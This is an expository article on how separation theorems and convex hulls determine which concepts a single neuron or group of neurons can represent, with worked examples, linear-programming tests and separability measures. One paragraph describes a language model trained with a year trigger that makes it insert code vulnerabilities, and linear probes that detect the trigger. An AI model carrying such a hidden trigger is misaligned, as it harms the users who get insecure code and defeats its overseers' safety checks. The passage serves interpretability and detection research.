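# Which concepts a neural network unit can represent: separation theorems, convex hulls and concept-based interpretability

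## Neurons, concepts and convex hulls

An artificial neural network consists of neurons, which are small functions that multiply each number in a list by a weight, add up the results and a constant, and pass the total through a simple rule. A neuron that switches on when its total passes a threshold splits its possible inputs along a flat boundary, which is a line for inputs of two numbers, a plane for three, and a hyperplane in general. Some sets of inputs can't be separated from others by such a boundary, whatever the weights. Separation theorems, a part of convex geometry that goes back to Hermann Minkowski, give the exact conditions under which a flat boundary can separate two sets.

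These conditions matter for any attempt to explain a network by labeling its parts with human words. The claim that a neuron detects dogs, for example, implies that a flat boundary separates pictures of dogs from all other pictures, and for some arrangements of the pictures no such boundary exists. The central question is which sets of inputs a single neuron can separate from all others, which require a group of neurons, and which require a deeper network. This question matters for checking AI systems because two models with identical outputs can rely on very different internal computations, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Testing outputs therefore cannot settle what a system represents, and inspecting part of the system settles it only if that part is able to represent the concept.

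### A layer's output as a point

Neurons come in layers, and all the neurons of a fully connected layer take the same inputs. Grosse and Ba, in *Multilayer Perceptrons*, their slides for a University of Toronto course, write such a layer in one line:

y = φ(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, W is a table of weights with one row per neuron, b is the list of constants (the biases), and φ is the activation function, which acts on each entry separately. The output y is the list of the layer's activations, one number per neuron.

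A list of two numbers specifies a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of three specifies a point in a room. In the same way, a list of 768 numbers specifies a point in a 768-dimensional space. Nobody can picture that space, but straight lines, distances and averages are calculated there with the same arithmetic. A layer's activation space is the space whose points are the lists of numbers the layer produces. Each input, whether a photograph or a word in its sentence, corresponds to one point in this space. A human concept such as "dog" then corresponds to the set of points produced by photographs of dogs.

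A neuron's boundary lies in the space of its inputs, which for a neuron deep in a network is the activation space of the previous layer. The same photographs form a different cloud of points at each layer, so whether a neuron can pick out dogs depends on which layer's activations it receives.

### One neuron, one half-space

The most convenient neuron for geometry uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as its activation function. It computes a score z and then an activation a:

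z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

a = max(0, z)

A negative score becomes zero and a positive score passes through unchanged, so the neuron is active exactly where z is greater than zero. This set of points is the neuron's activation region.

A neuron with two inputs, both weights equal to 1 and a bias of −1.5 has the score x₁ + x₂ − 1.5. At (1, 1) the score is 0.5, so the neuron is active. At (1, 0) the score is −0.5 and at (0, 0) it is −1.5, so the neuron outputs zero at both points. The score is zero along the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, and every point beyond that line, however far out, belongs to the activation region. Raising the bias to −0.5 moves the line towards the origin without changing its slope, and the neuron then also becomes active at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

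The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. The points with score zero form a hyperplane perpendicular to the weight vector w. The score is constant along the hyperplane and increases at a constant rate in the direction of w, and dividing it by the length of w gives the distance from the boundary. The activation region is therefore the half-space on one side of the hyperplane. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that this half-space is open, meaning that it excludes the boundary, and that the only exception is a neuron whose weights are all zero, which is active either everywhere or nowhere. Multiplying the weights and the bias by the same positive number rescales the activations but does not change the region.

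All of this depends on the neuron having the form above. The original transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, used ReLU, but Barez and colleagues list later models, such as Llama 3, that use a gated design called SwiGLU. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, applies a nonlinear function to one, and multiplies the results. Its output is positive where the two sums have the same sign, which is a pair of opposite wedges. For such models, the half-space result applies more to the linear classifiers and ReLU networks that researchers train on the model's activations than to its own neurons.

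### Convex sets, hulls and the separation theorem

A set of points is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A filled disc is convex, but a ring is not, because a segment joining opposite sides of the ring passes through the hole.

Half-spaces are convex, and most limits on single neurons follow from this. A point partway along a segment is a weighted average of the two ends. Because a neuron's score is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, its score at that point is the same weighted average of the scores at the ends. If both of those scores are positive, so is their average. So a neuron that is active at two points is active at every point between them, and the same argument holds for inactivity.

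The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. For nails in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. The hull consists of all weighted averages of the set's points, where the weights are never negative and add up to one. For example, the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) give (0.3, 0.2), which lies inside their triangle. By Carathéodory's theorem, every point of a hull in n dimensions is a weighted average of at most n + 1 points of the set, so three points are enough in the plane and 769 in 768 dimensions. A neuron that is active on every point of a concept is also active on the concept's whole convex hull, including parts that contain no examples of the concept.

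In the other direction, the hyperplane separation theorem guarantees that some hyperplane runs between any two convex sets with no point in common. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Separating Hyperplane Theorem* gives a version in which both sets are closed (they include their edges) and at least one is compact, which in ordinary finite-dimensional space means closed and bounded. Under these conditions, the hyperplane can avoid touching either set.

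A straight wall can separate any two islands with convex coastlines. The wall crosses the middle of the shortest possible bridge between them, at right angles to it, and never meets land. If some point of the left island did reach the wall, convexity would put the straight path from the left end of the bridge to that point entirely on the island. The first steps along this path would lead closer to the other island, so a shorter bridge would exist, contradicting the choice of the shortest one.

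The shortest segment between two disjoint convex hulls gives the weights and bias of a neuron that separates them. Suppose the segment runs from (1, 1) in the left hull to (3, 1) in the right. Subtracting the left endpoint from the right gives the weights (2, 0), and placing the boundary at the midpoint (2, 1) gives a bias of −4. The neuron's score, 2x₁ − 4, is 2 at the right endpoint and at least 2 throughout the right hull. It is −2 at the left endpoint and at most −2 throughout the left hull.

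The theorem requires convexity. A disc in the middle of a ring doesn't touch the ring, but no line separates the two, because any line that misses the disc leaves part of the ring on the disc's side. Real data are scattered points and so are not convex, but the theorem applies to their convex hulls. If the hulls of two finite sets share no point, a hyperplane separates the sets. If the hulls share a point, no neuron can separate the sets, because it would have to be both active and inactive at that point. Zhang and colleagues base their exact condition for a single neuron on this fact.

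### Exclusive-or

The smallest case in which a single neuron fails is exclusive-or, the logical function of two inputs that is true when exactly one of them is on. With 1 for on and 0 for off, the four possible inputs are the corners of a square. To represent the function, a neuron must be active at (0, 1) and (1, 0) and inactive at (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Corner | Exclusive-or | Condition on the neuron |
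|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | false | b ≤ 0 |
| (1, 0) | true | w₁ + b > 0 |
| (0, 1) | true | w₂ + b > 0 |
| (1, 1) | false | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the conditions for the two true corners gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding those for the two false corners gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, so no weights satisfy both. This is also visible geometrically, because the convex hulls of the true corners and the false corners are the two diagonals of the square, which cross at (0.5, 0.5).

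The four possible values of two binary inputs are the corners of a square, and there are 16 ways to label those corners true or false. A single neuron can produce 14 of them, all except exclusive-or and its opposite. With more inputs, a single neuron can't produce most labelings. It can produce 104 of the 256 labelings for three inputs, and 1,882 of the 65,536 for four, which is under 3 percent.

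The point became famous through a dispute about the perceptron, a trainable threshold device that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such devices can and cannot compute. Barez and colleagues treat it as an early attempt to classify what neural networks can represent, and say its results contributed to a temporary decline in neural-network research.

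People have long argued about how much of that decline to blame on the book, and the popular version of the story is imprecise. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of threshold neurons can compute any logical function, so nobody in the field believed that networks were as limited as a single neuron. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron with one intermediate layer cannot compute parity, which is whether an odd number of inputs is on, unless at least one neuron in that layer connects to every input. Exclusive-or is the two-input case of parity. The theorem was a problem for designs whose neurons each connect to only a few inputs, but it did not rule out larger networks. Lecture notes from Columbia University show how to compute exclusive-or with two intermediate neurons, one that is active when at least one input is on and one that is active when both are.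 The output neuron then has to be active only when the first neuron is on and the second is off, and a single line can separate that case from the others.

### Human concepts inside a network

Concept-based interpretability is the attempt to describe a network's internal state in human concepts. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, define an interpretation as a function from one vector space to another. The first space represents what the machine works with, such as pixel values and activations, and the second represents the concepts people use. Kim and colleagues do not expect the function to be perfect, and they accept that it will miss some human concepts altogether.

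Concept-based interpretability methods use examples to define a concept. Pictures of hairstyles and textures, for instance, can define "curly", even if the network's training data had no such label. Zhang and colleagues go further and identify the concept with its set of examples. These examples can be represented as a set of points, and the separation theorems can then be applied to its convex hull. A philosopher may well object that "curly" means more than a set of pictures. Barez and colleagues prefer a broader definition of a concept, as a distinct and reusable unit of information that may not have a human name.

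Zhang and colleagues distinguish two tasks. In concept learning, a researcher starts with a concept and looks for a unit that matches it. A unit is one neuron, or a chosen set of neurons that counts as active only when all of them are. In neuron interpretation, the researcher starts with a unit, collects the inputs that activate it, and looks for a concept that describes them. The two tasks can give different answers. In an illustration by Zhang and colleagues, starting from "tiger" leads to three neurons that cover all the tigers, but interpreting one of those neurons shows that it also covers the cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when, like this one, it is active for several concepts that people regard as unrelated.

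Three tools do much of this work, and flat boundaries run through all of them:

- A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a layer's activations to predict a label.
- A concept vector, in the method of Kim and colleagues, is the direction at right angles to a hyperplane that separates a concept's examples from other examples in activation space.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few active neurons out of a very large set.

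To use a probe or concept vector, researchers first choose a concept, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces thousands or millions of units, and researchers then look for the concepts they represent.

Barez and colleagues describe a language model that researchers trained to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, linear probes trained to predict from the model's activations whether the trigger was present scored a randomly chosen triggered case above a randomly chosen untriggered one more than 99 percent of the time. So the two kinds of case lay almost entirely on opposite sides of a hyperplane. This does not show that the model used the hyperplane, and Barez and colleagues count probing as correlational evidence unless someone also intervenes on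 the activations.

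## Deciding what counts as representing a concept

To test whether part of a network represents "dog", a researcher must choose which layer's activation space to examine, which examples count as dogs and which as the contrast, which neuron or group of neurons to test, and how close a match counts as success. Each choice can change the result of the test.

Eight points in the plane are enough to show this. The concept consists of (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the corners of a small square around the origin. The non-concept points are (3, 0), (0, 3), (−3, 0) and (0, −3), which lie farther out along the axes. In this corner example, consider the neuron

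a = max(0, x + y + 2.5)

The neuron's score is 4.5 at (1, 1), 2.5 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and 0.5 at (−1, −1), so the neuron is active on the whole concept. It is inactive at (−3, 0) and (0, −3), where the score is −0.5, but wrongly active at (3, 0) and (0, 3), where the score is 5.5.

Precision is the share of the activating points that belong to the concept, here 4/6. Recall is the share of the concept's points that activate the neuron, here 4/4. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.8. F1 equals 1 only when the activating points are exactly the concept's points.

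### The layer and its points

A concept that no neuron can separate in one layer's activation space, such as exclusive-or, may be easy to separate in the next. A failed test therefore rules out a representation only in the space tested. Even when a test succeeds, the network may also represent the concept elsewhere. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal in language models. Researchers found a single direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing, but other layers and components may encode refusal in ways nobody has identified.

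The layer also determines whether it makes sense to ask about single coordinates. In a hidden layer with ReLU, a single neuron is a sensible candidate for a concept because the activation function acts on each coordinate separately. In a transformer, every layer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream. Barez and colleagues point out that no operation singles out the stream's individual coordinates, so rotating its axes would preserve the computation. The better candidates there are directions, or the neurons of a sparse autoencoder that reads the stream.

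One input can also produce many points. DINOv3, an image model whose activations Zhang and colleagues study, turns a photograph into 201 vectors, 196 of which correspond to patches of the picture. Researchers then have to decide whether "dog" applies to every patch of a dog photograph, including those that show only grass. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) calls this choice granularity, and the studies it compares range from labeling whole inputs to labeling single pixels.

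### The contrast set

Leaving (3, 0) and (0, 3) out of the corner example removes both of the neuron's errors and raises its F1 from 0.8 to 1, although its weights do not change.

Whether a suitable neuron exists can even depend on the contrast set. The neuron max(0, 2 − x) separates the concept from (3, 0), and a similar neuron does so for each of the other three points. No single neuron separates the concept from all four, because the convex hulls of the concept and of the non-concept points both contain the origin. Likewise, the claim that a neuron separates dogs from cats is much weaker than the claim that it separates dogs from everything else in the data.

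The F1 score also depends on the ratio of contrast examples to concept examples, even when the kinds of contrast example stay the same. Suppose each non-concept point stood for ten examples. The neuron would then be active on 4 concept examples and 20 others, and its F1 would fall to 0.29.

Zhang and colleagues found a gap of this kind in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They looked for sparse-autoencoder neurons that are active on most tokens (words or word fragments) starting with a given letter. A second language model wrote a short rule describing the tokens that activate such a neuron, then used only that rule to pick out new tokens. One rule for the letter b scored 0.93 on a held-out sample, but its F1 on the whole test vocabulary was 0.55. The sample contained a fixed number of tokens from each group, regardless of the groups' true proportions, so making a rule much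 too broad barely lowered its score.

### The unit and its threshold

Zhang and colleagues require a unit to contain at least one neuron, because an empty selection would count as active everywhere and so cover any concept. At the other extreme, specifying whether each neuron in the layer is on or off can give a region too small to contain a whole concept.

Calling a neuron "active" also requires a threshold. Zhang and colleagues count every activation above zero, but many studies look only at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. Perhaps the most common way to check a proposed label, described by Oikarinen and colleagues, is to show people these inputs and ask whether the label fits them. In the corner example, the two strongest activations are at (3, 0) and (0, 3). Someone who looked only at these two points would see no member of the concept, even though the neuron is active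 on every member. A point with a high activation lies far inside the neuron's half-space, but it need not be a typical member of the concept.

A label may be too broad even when the strongest examples fit it. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active on pictures of two dogs and a cat but inactive on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Checking the strongest examples measures only the share of activating inputs that fit the label, so "animal" rates as highly as the correct label, "pet", although the neuron is inactive on half of the animals. Oikarinen and colleagues call this share recall because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity, whereas Zhang and colleagues call it precision because they treat the neuron's activity as a prediction of the label. Comparing figures across papers therefore requires checking how each paper defines these terms.

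Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures to find ones that avoid such mistakes. They deleted half of a concept's labels at random, or added extra ones, and checked whether the score fell. Only five passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union, which divides the number of examples in both sets by the number in either. They consider passing necessary but not sufficient for a measure to be reliable.

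### Detection, separation and approximation

Zhang and colleagues define three standards for a match. Let C be the concept's set of points and θ the set of data points on which the unit is active. Let μ assign the data points weights that add up to 1, such as 1/8 for each point in the corner example.

- **Detection:** the unit is active on the whole concept, except perhaps on a part with zero weight. In symbols, μ(C \ θ) = 0, where C \ θ is the part of C outside θ.
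- **Separation:** every concept point activates all the unit's neurons, and every other data point fails to activate at least one of them.
- **Approximation:** the unit's activation region fits the concept throughout the surrounding space, including places with no data, with an error of at most ε.

Detection is a low bar. The neuron max(0, x + y + 100) detects the corner concept, but it is active on all eight points and so detects every other concept in the data as well. Separation rules this out. When it is imperfect, its error is the weight of the symmetric difference C Δ θ, which contains the points that belong to exactly one of the two sets:

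e_sep = μ(C Δ θ) = μ(θ \ C) + μ(C \ θ)

The first term measures wrongly included points and the second measures missed ones. For the neuron max(0, x + y + 2.5), the terms are 2/8 and 0, so the error is 25 percent. F1 follows from the same quantities:

F1 = 1 − e_sep / (μ(C) + μ(θ)) = 1 − 0.25 / (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.8

F1 is 1 exactly when the error is zero, but the two measures can rank imperfect units differently. A unit active on all eight points has an error of 4/8 and an F1 of 0.67. A unit active only at (1, 1) has a smaller error, 3/8, but its F1 is only 0.4. So when half the examples belong to the concept, an F1 of 0.67 is no evidence of selectivity, because a unit that is always active achieves it.

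Approximation needs a second weighting, ν, which covers the surrounding space. Writing θ̃ for the unit's whole activation region, with or without data in it, the error is

e_app = ν(C Δ θ̃)

Four isolated points have no area, so if ν spread its weight evenly over the plane, a unit that was never active would have zero error. The concept therefore has to be a region, and we use the filled square where x and y both lie between −1 and 1. We spread ν's weight evenly over the larger square where both lie between −4 and 4, which has area 64.

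Adding the mirror-image neuron max(0, 2.5 − x − y) to the original one gives a unit that is active on the strip where x + y lies between −2.5 and 2.5. The strip covers 33.75 of the 64 units of area, and all but 4 lie outside the concept, so the error is 29.75/64, or 46 percent. Four other neurons can enclose the square where x and y both lie between −2 and 2. The square has an area of 16, of which 12 lies outside the concept, so the error is 12/64, or 19 percent.

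| Activation region | Neurons | F1 on the eight points | Separation error | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y above −2.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 25% | 70% |
| Strip, x + y from −2.5 to 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 46% |
| Square, x and y from −2 to 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 19% |
| Square, x and y from −0.99 to 0.99 | 4 | 0 | 50% | 0.1% |

The strip and the larger square separate the data equally well, but they differ on new inputs. The point (3, −3), which is far from the concept, is in the strip but not in the square. Zhang and colleagues consider approximation relevant to detecting anomalies and discovering new concepts, where inputs may fall in regions the data doesn't cover.

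Zhang and colleagues present the three standards as increasingly strong, but in the last row of the table, a square very slightly smaller than the concept approximates it almost perfectly and still misses all four concept points in the data. They explain in an appendix that a small approximation error limits the separation error only if ν gives enough weight to the data. If a share α of the weight goes to the data, the separation error is at most e_app/α. With half the weight on the eight data points, the approximation error of the slightly smaller square rises from 0.1 to 25 percent.

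Requiring units to exclude blank space can increase their errors on real data. Zhang and colleagues added artificial points outside the convex hull of their data and selected units that had to exclude them. When these points made up 20 percent of the total, the units wrongly included 2.2 percent of them for a set of photographs and 0.6 percent for sentences from Yelp reviews. But giving the artificial points more weight raised the error on the real photographs from 4.1 to 6.6 percent in one type of sparse autoencoder. The artificial points may also be easier to exclude than real inputs that closely resemble the concept.

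The right standard for representing a concept depends on what the standard is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that one can interpret a network only relative to a chosen scale and measure of precision. A guarantee about a critical system may need an interpretation that fits the network very closely, while a rougher one may be enough to monitor a model. By the same reasoning, separation may be enough for a monitor whose future inputs resemble its test data, but not for one that must handle unfamiliar inputs.

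### What a set of examples leaves out

All these standards compare one set with another, which assumes that a concept is a set. Zhang and colleagues relate this assumption to an old philosophical dispute. Platonists hold that a concept is an abstract entity that exists independently of its instances, while class nominalists hold that it is the set of things it applies to (its extension). Zhang and colleagues adopt the class-nominalist view because researchers already use examples to infer and check what neurons mean, and because it lets them measure the mismatch between a neuron and a concept.

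The set view loses some distinctions that people make. According to the classical theory, which *Formalising Concepts as Grounded Abstractions* (2021) describes but does not endorse, a concept is a definition that gives necessary and sufficient conditions for membership. "Bachelor", for instance, means an unmarried male human. Unlike a list of known bachelors, this definition also covers bachelors nobody has met. In the corner example, "less than 2 from the origin" and "neither coordinate is zero" pick out the same four of the eight points, so they are one concept under the set view, even though only the second rule includes (5, 5). More varied data would separate these two rules, but for any finite dataset there are other distinct rules that pick out the same points.

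Sets also have no degrees of membership. Oikarinen and colleagues record the fraction of people who think a label fits an input, but some of the measures they study round this fraction to yes or no. A picture that six out of ten people call striped then counts the same as one that all ten call striped.

A more serious omission concerns what the network does with the information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the variables in a model's computation to subatomic particles, unseen things that researchers have to posit and then discover. Following Jacqueline Harding, they set three conditions for activations to represent a property:

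- **Information:** the activations correlate with the property well enough for a probe to predict it.
- **Use:** the model relies on this information, so removing it makes the model worse at its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can be wrong about the property. Copying in activations from an input that has it should make the model more likely to mistake another input for one that has it too.

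If the inputs that activate a neuron match the examples of a concept, that is evidence only that the neuron carries information about the concept. The network may not use that information. For example, a neuron could be active on every picture of a dog and on no other picture, even if no later layer used its output. It would perfectly meet the standards of detection and separation, but deleting it would not change what the network does.

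## Testing whether one neuron can separate a concept

Whether one neuron can separate a concept from the rest of the data depends only on how two convex hulls lie. Let C be the concept and D the set of non-concept points. Zhang and colleagues assume that C is closed and bounded and that the data as a whole are bounded, which is true of any finite dataset. They then prove this theorem:

One neuron can separate C from D if and only if the convex hull of C shares no point with the closure of the convex hull of D.

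The closure of a set consists of the set itself and every point that its members come arbitrarily close to.

Suppose first that a neuron separates C from D. The score of a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of their scores, so the neuron's score is positive throughout C's hull and zero or negative throughout D's hull. Because the score is continuous, it is also zero or negative on the closure of D's hull. C's hull therefore shares no points with that closure.

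Now suppose that the two sets share no point. Both are closed and bounded, so there is a closest pair of points, u in C's hull and v in the closed hull of D. As before, the segment between them gives a neuron with weights w = u − v and a boundary at the midpoint, so its score is |w|²/2 at u and −|w|²/2 at v. If p is any other point of C's hull, the points u + t(p − u), for t between 0 and 1, also belong to the hull. Their squared distance from v is

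|w|² + 2t w·(p − u) + t²|p − u|²

If w·(p − u) were negative, a small enough t would make this less than |w|², and u would not be the closest point. So p scores at least as high as u. Similarly, no point of D's closed hull scores higher than v, so the neuron separates C from D.

The closure matters when data fill a continuous region; for finite datasets, the hulls are already closed. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the data are all numbers from 0 to 2 and the concept is all numbers from 0 to 1, inclusive. The non-concept points start just above 1, so the two hulls share no point. But no neuron separates them, because a neuron with a positive score at 1 also has a positive score slightly beyond 1. Taking the closure adds 1 to the non-concept hull, so the hulls meet and the test gives the right answer. In practice, the lack of exact separation makes no difference here, since max(0,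 1 − x) misses only the number 1, which has zero weight if the data are spread evenly.

Each concept in a family can have its own separating neuron exactly when each passes the test against everything outside it. The family then needs as many neurons as it has concepts, because a neuron has only one activation region and cannot match two different sets exactly. Concepts that are separable in pairs can still fail the test. If three concepts are clusters around 0, 1 and 2 on a line, a boundary can separate any two of them, but no single boundary separates the middle cluster from both of the others. Something similar may happen with the sentences from Yelp reviews that Zhang and colleagues studied. Of the five star ratings, a linear classifier separated one-star sentences from all the rest most easily and four-star sentences least easily, as one might expect if the ratings lay roughly in order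 from bad to good.

### The test as a linear program

For finite data, a computer can run the test as a linear program, which is a problem of minimizing a weighted sum of unknowns under conditions that are also weighted sums. The unknowns here are the neuron's weights w, its bias b and a shortfall t:

minimize t, subject to

- w·c + b ≥ 1 − t for every concept point c
- w·d + b ≤ −1 + t for every non-concept point d
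- t ≥ 0

Setting w and b to zero and t to 1 always satisfies the conditions, so the minimum is never above 1. If any solution has t below 1, its scores are positive on the concept and negative elsewhere, and multiplying w and b by a large enough number brings t down to 0. The minimum is therefore either 0 or 1. (A separating neuron may score exactly zero at a non-concept point, but with finitely many points, lowering the bias slightly makes that score negative without switching off any concept point.)

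If the minimum is 0, the solver's w and b define a separating neuron. If it is 1, no such neuron exists, and the solver can also return a proof. Solvers normally return a multiplier for each condition along with the solution. This is a non-negative number that measures how much the condition limits the result. By the duality theorem of linear programming, when the minimum is 1 the multipliers add up to 1/2 over the concept points and 1/2 over the non-concept points, and the two weighted sums of points are equal. Doubling the multipliers turns both sums into weighted averages equal to the same point, which therefore lies in both hulls.

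In the corner example, where the concept is the four points (±1, ±1) and the non-concept points are (±3, 0) and (0, ±3), the minimum is 1. One proof is

(1, 1) = 1/2 (3, 0) + 1/3 (0, 3) + 1/6 (−3, 0)

A neuron that is inactive at the three points on the right is therefore also inactive at (1, 1), so no neuron can be active at even this one concept point while being inactive at all the non-concept points.

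Anyone can check this equation by hand without trusting the solver, and can check a successful result by computing the returned neuron's score at each data point. These checks are worth making when the hulls almost touch, because reaching t = 0 then requires very large weights and rounding can lead the solver to the wrong answer. For activations with 768 numbers, the program has 770 unknowns and one condition per data point, plus the condition t ≥ 0.

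### Why four points are enough to show failure

The proof above uses only four of the eight points. Paul Kirchberger proved in his 1902 dissertation that four points are always enough in the plane. If no line correctly separates a finite set of points, then some group of at most four of them can't be correctly separated by a line either. In n dimensions, n + 2 points are enough.

A proof in the plane needs at most four points because the multipliers must satisfy four equations. Two equations make the weighted sums agree in each coordinate, and two make the multipliers add up to 1/2 on each side. If five or more multipliers are above zero, four equations are too few to determine them, so they can change together in some direction while all the equations still hold. Moving in that direction until one multiplier reaches zero removes a point from the proof. Repeating this leaves at most four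 points. With n coordinates there are n + 2 equations, so the same argument leaves at most n + 2 points.

If no neuron can separate a concept in a 768-dimensional activation space, some set of at most 770 examples is therefore always enough to prove it, however many millions the dataset contains. Adding more data cannot undo the failure. A small set of examples cannot prove that separation succeeds on the whole dataset, because one more example may make the hulls touch.

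The examples in the proof are also a sensible place to look for labeling mistakes, although correcting one mistake may not make the concept separable. If (1, 1) turned out not to belong to the corner concept, the other three corners would still lie in the hull of the non-concept points.

### Grading a near miss

One mislabeled photograph can turn the program's answer from 0 to 1, and the answer does not indicate whether the concept fails by one example or by thousands. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, define a measure that makes this distinction. It requires the half-space to contain every example of the concept and counts the other examples that it has to let in. For a concept A and a set of competing examples B, the directional linear separability measure is

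s(A, B) = 1 − m/|A|

where |A| is the number of examples in A, and m is the smallest number of examples from B in any half-space that contains all of A.

The measure is 1 exactly when one neuron can separate A from B. It is 0 when the neuron must include as many examples from B as there are in A, and negative when it must include more.

In the corner example, the neuron max(0, x + y + 2.5) is active on all four concept points and on two non-concept points, (3, 0) and (0, 3). No neuron that covers the concept can do better. A neuron that was inactive on three of the four non-concept points would be inactive on an opposite pair, such as (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and therefore also at the origin, halfway between them. But the origin lies in the concept's hull, so a neuron that covers the concept must be active there. Hence m = 2 and s = 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. If (0, 0) is added to the non-concept points,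 any neuron that covers the concept must be active on at least three of them, and s falls to 0.25.

The measure is called directional because exchanging the two sets changes the result. Any half-space that contains the four original non-concept points also contains all four corners, so s is 0 in that direction. Like F1, s also depends on the ratio of concept to non-concept examples. With ten examples at each non-concept point, s would be 1 − 20/4 = −4. This makes it hard to compare scores for concepts with very different numbers of examples.

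Wei and colleagues also show that at least one of the best half-spaces has a boundary that touches the concept's hull. If a boundary does not touch the hull, it can slide towards the hull until it does. The half-space still contains every concept example, and the move may remove intruders but cannot add any. In the corner example, the line x + y = −2.5 moves to x + y = −2, where it touches (−1, −1).

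### Changes of coordinates

Researchers often rescale, shift or rotate activations before analysing them. These operations are affine maps T(x) = Mx + r, where M is a matrix and r is a fixed shift. If the map is invertible, it leaves the measure unchanged.

To prove this, take any neuron with weights w and bias b, and define new weights w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw and a new bias b′ = b − w′·r. At the transformed point T(x), the new neuron's score is

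w′·(Mx + r) + b′ = w·x + w′·r + b − w′·r = w·x + b

Every example keeps its old score, so the new neuron covers the same concept examples and has the same intruders. The inverse map likewise turns every neuron in the new coordinates into one in the old coordinates. The smallest number of intruders is therefore the same in both coordinate systems, and so is s.

For example, if we replace x with X = 2x + 5 and leave y alone, the neuron's score x + y + 2.5 becomes 0.5X + y. The concept point (1, 1) moves to (7, 1), and its score is still 4.5.

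Wei and colleagues prove a more general version that also covers maps into a space with more dimensions, as long as no two points map to the same place. The weights can point in more directions in the larger space, but each direction either reproduces a half-space from the original space or gives every example the same score. In the second case, a neuron that covers the concept also admits every competitor, which is never an improvement. Widening a layer therefore does not increase s by itself, and any increase has to come from a nonlinear step such as an activation function.

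They tested this on a vision transformer, an image model, trained on pictures from 200 classes. They mapped 72,000 boundaries through the linear layer that increases the activations' dimension inside a block of the network. Of 7.2 billion decisions about which side of a boundary an example lay on, 84 changed, which is consistent with rounding error.

Calculating s exactly for such a network takes a lot of computation, because it requires finding the best choice of intruders to let in. Wei and colleagues instead trained linear classifiers with a heavy penalty for missing members of the concept, and kept only the boundaries that missed none. The best of these gives a lower bound on s, and a bound of 1 proves that the class is separable. In the trained model, 177 of the 200 classes reached 1 from the third of the twelve blocks onwards. The method does not determine whether the other 23 are separable,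 but the linear program could, since testing separability does not require choosing intruders. Having many dimensions makes separation easier, so the high count is less impressive than it looks.

### Margin and error

A more familiar tool is the support vector machine (SVM), which fits a linear classifier. When two sets are separable, it finds the boundary farthest from the nearest example on either side. This is the boundary from the proof of the theorem, halfway along the shortest segment between the hulls, and its distance to the nearest example is called the margin. The margin reflects the width of the gap between the hulls, whereas the directional measure s is 1 however narrow the gap is. But the margin depends on the coordinates. Multiplying all activations by ten makes it ten times as large, and stretching a single coordinate can change which boundary has the widest margin.

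When the sets overlap, the usual SVM gives each example a loss of max(0, 1 − z), where z is the score for a concept point and minus the score for any other. It minimizes the total loss plus a penalty on the length of the weights. This can give a poor classifier even when a better neuron exists. The corner example looks the same after a quarter turn, so any neuron has three rotated copies with the same total loss. Averaging the four neurons cancels their weights, and because the loss is convex, the average has a total loss no higher than that of the originals. The SVM therefore returns zero weights and treats all eight points alike, which gives an error of 50 percent. The neuron max(0, x + y + 2.5) gets six of the eight right. A high SVM error therefore suggests that a concept may be hard to separate, but it doesn't measure how well the best neuron could do. Zhang and colleagues use it only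 to pick out easy and hard concepts for their experiments.

Wei and colleagues prove that the accuracy of the best linear classifier is never below s, and that the two are equal only when the sets are separable. In the corner example, the accuracy is 0.75 and s is 0.5. One wrong label can make the difference much larger. Suppose 100 concept examples lie below zero on a line and 900 other examples lie at the integers from 1 to 900. One neuron separates them perfectly, so s is 1. If a mislabeled concept example is added at 450.5, the best linear classifier still gets 1,000 of the 1,001 examples right, but a half-space that contains the whole concept must also contain 450 other examples, so s drops to about −3.5. This makes s suitable for a monitor that must not miss any case. For data with noisy labels, the classifier's error is a better guide, and the linear program's proof of failure can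 help to find the examples responsible.

### Reading a neuron by ranges

So far a neuron has been either active or inactive, but its activation is a number, and someone reading it can use more than one threshold. In the corner example, this changes the verdict. The neuron max(0, x + y + 2.5) gives the following activations:

| Points | In the concept? | Activation | Above 0? | Between 0 and 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
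| (1, 1) | yes | 4.5 | yes | yes |
| (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | yes | 2.5 | yes | yes |
| (−1, −1) | yes | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| (3, 0) and (0, 3) | no | 5.5 | yes | no |
| (−3, 0) and (0, −3) | no | 0 | no | no |

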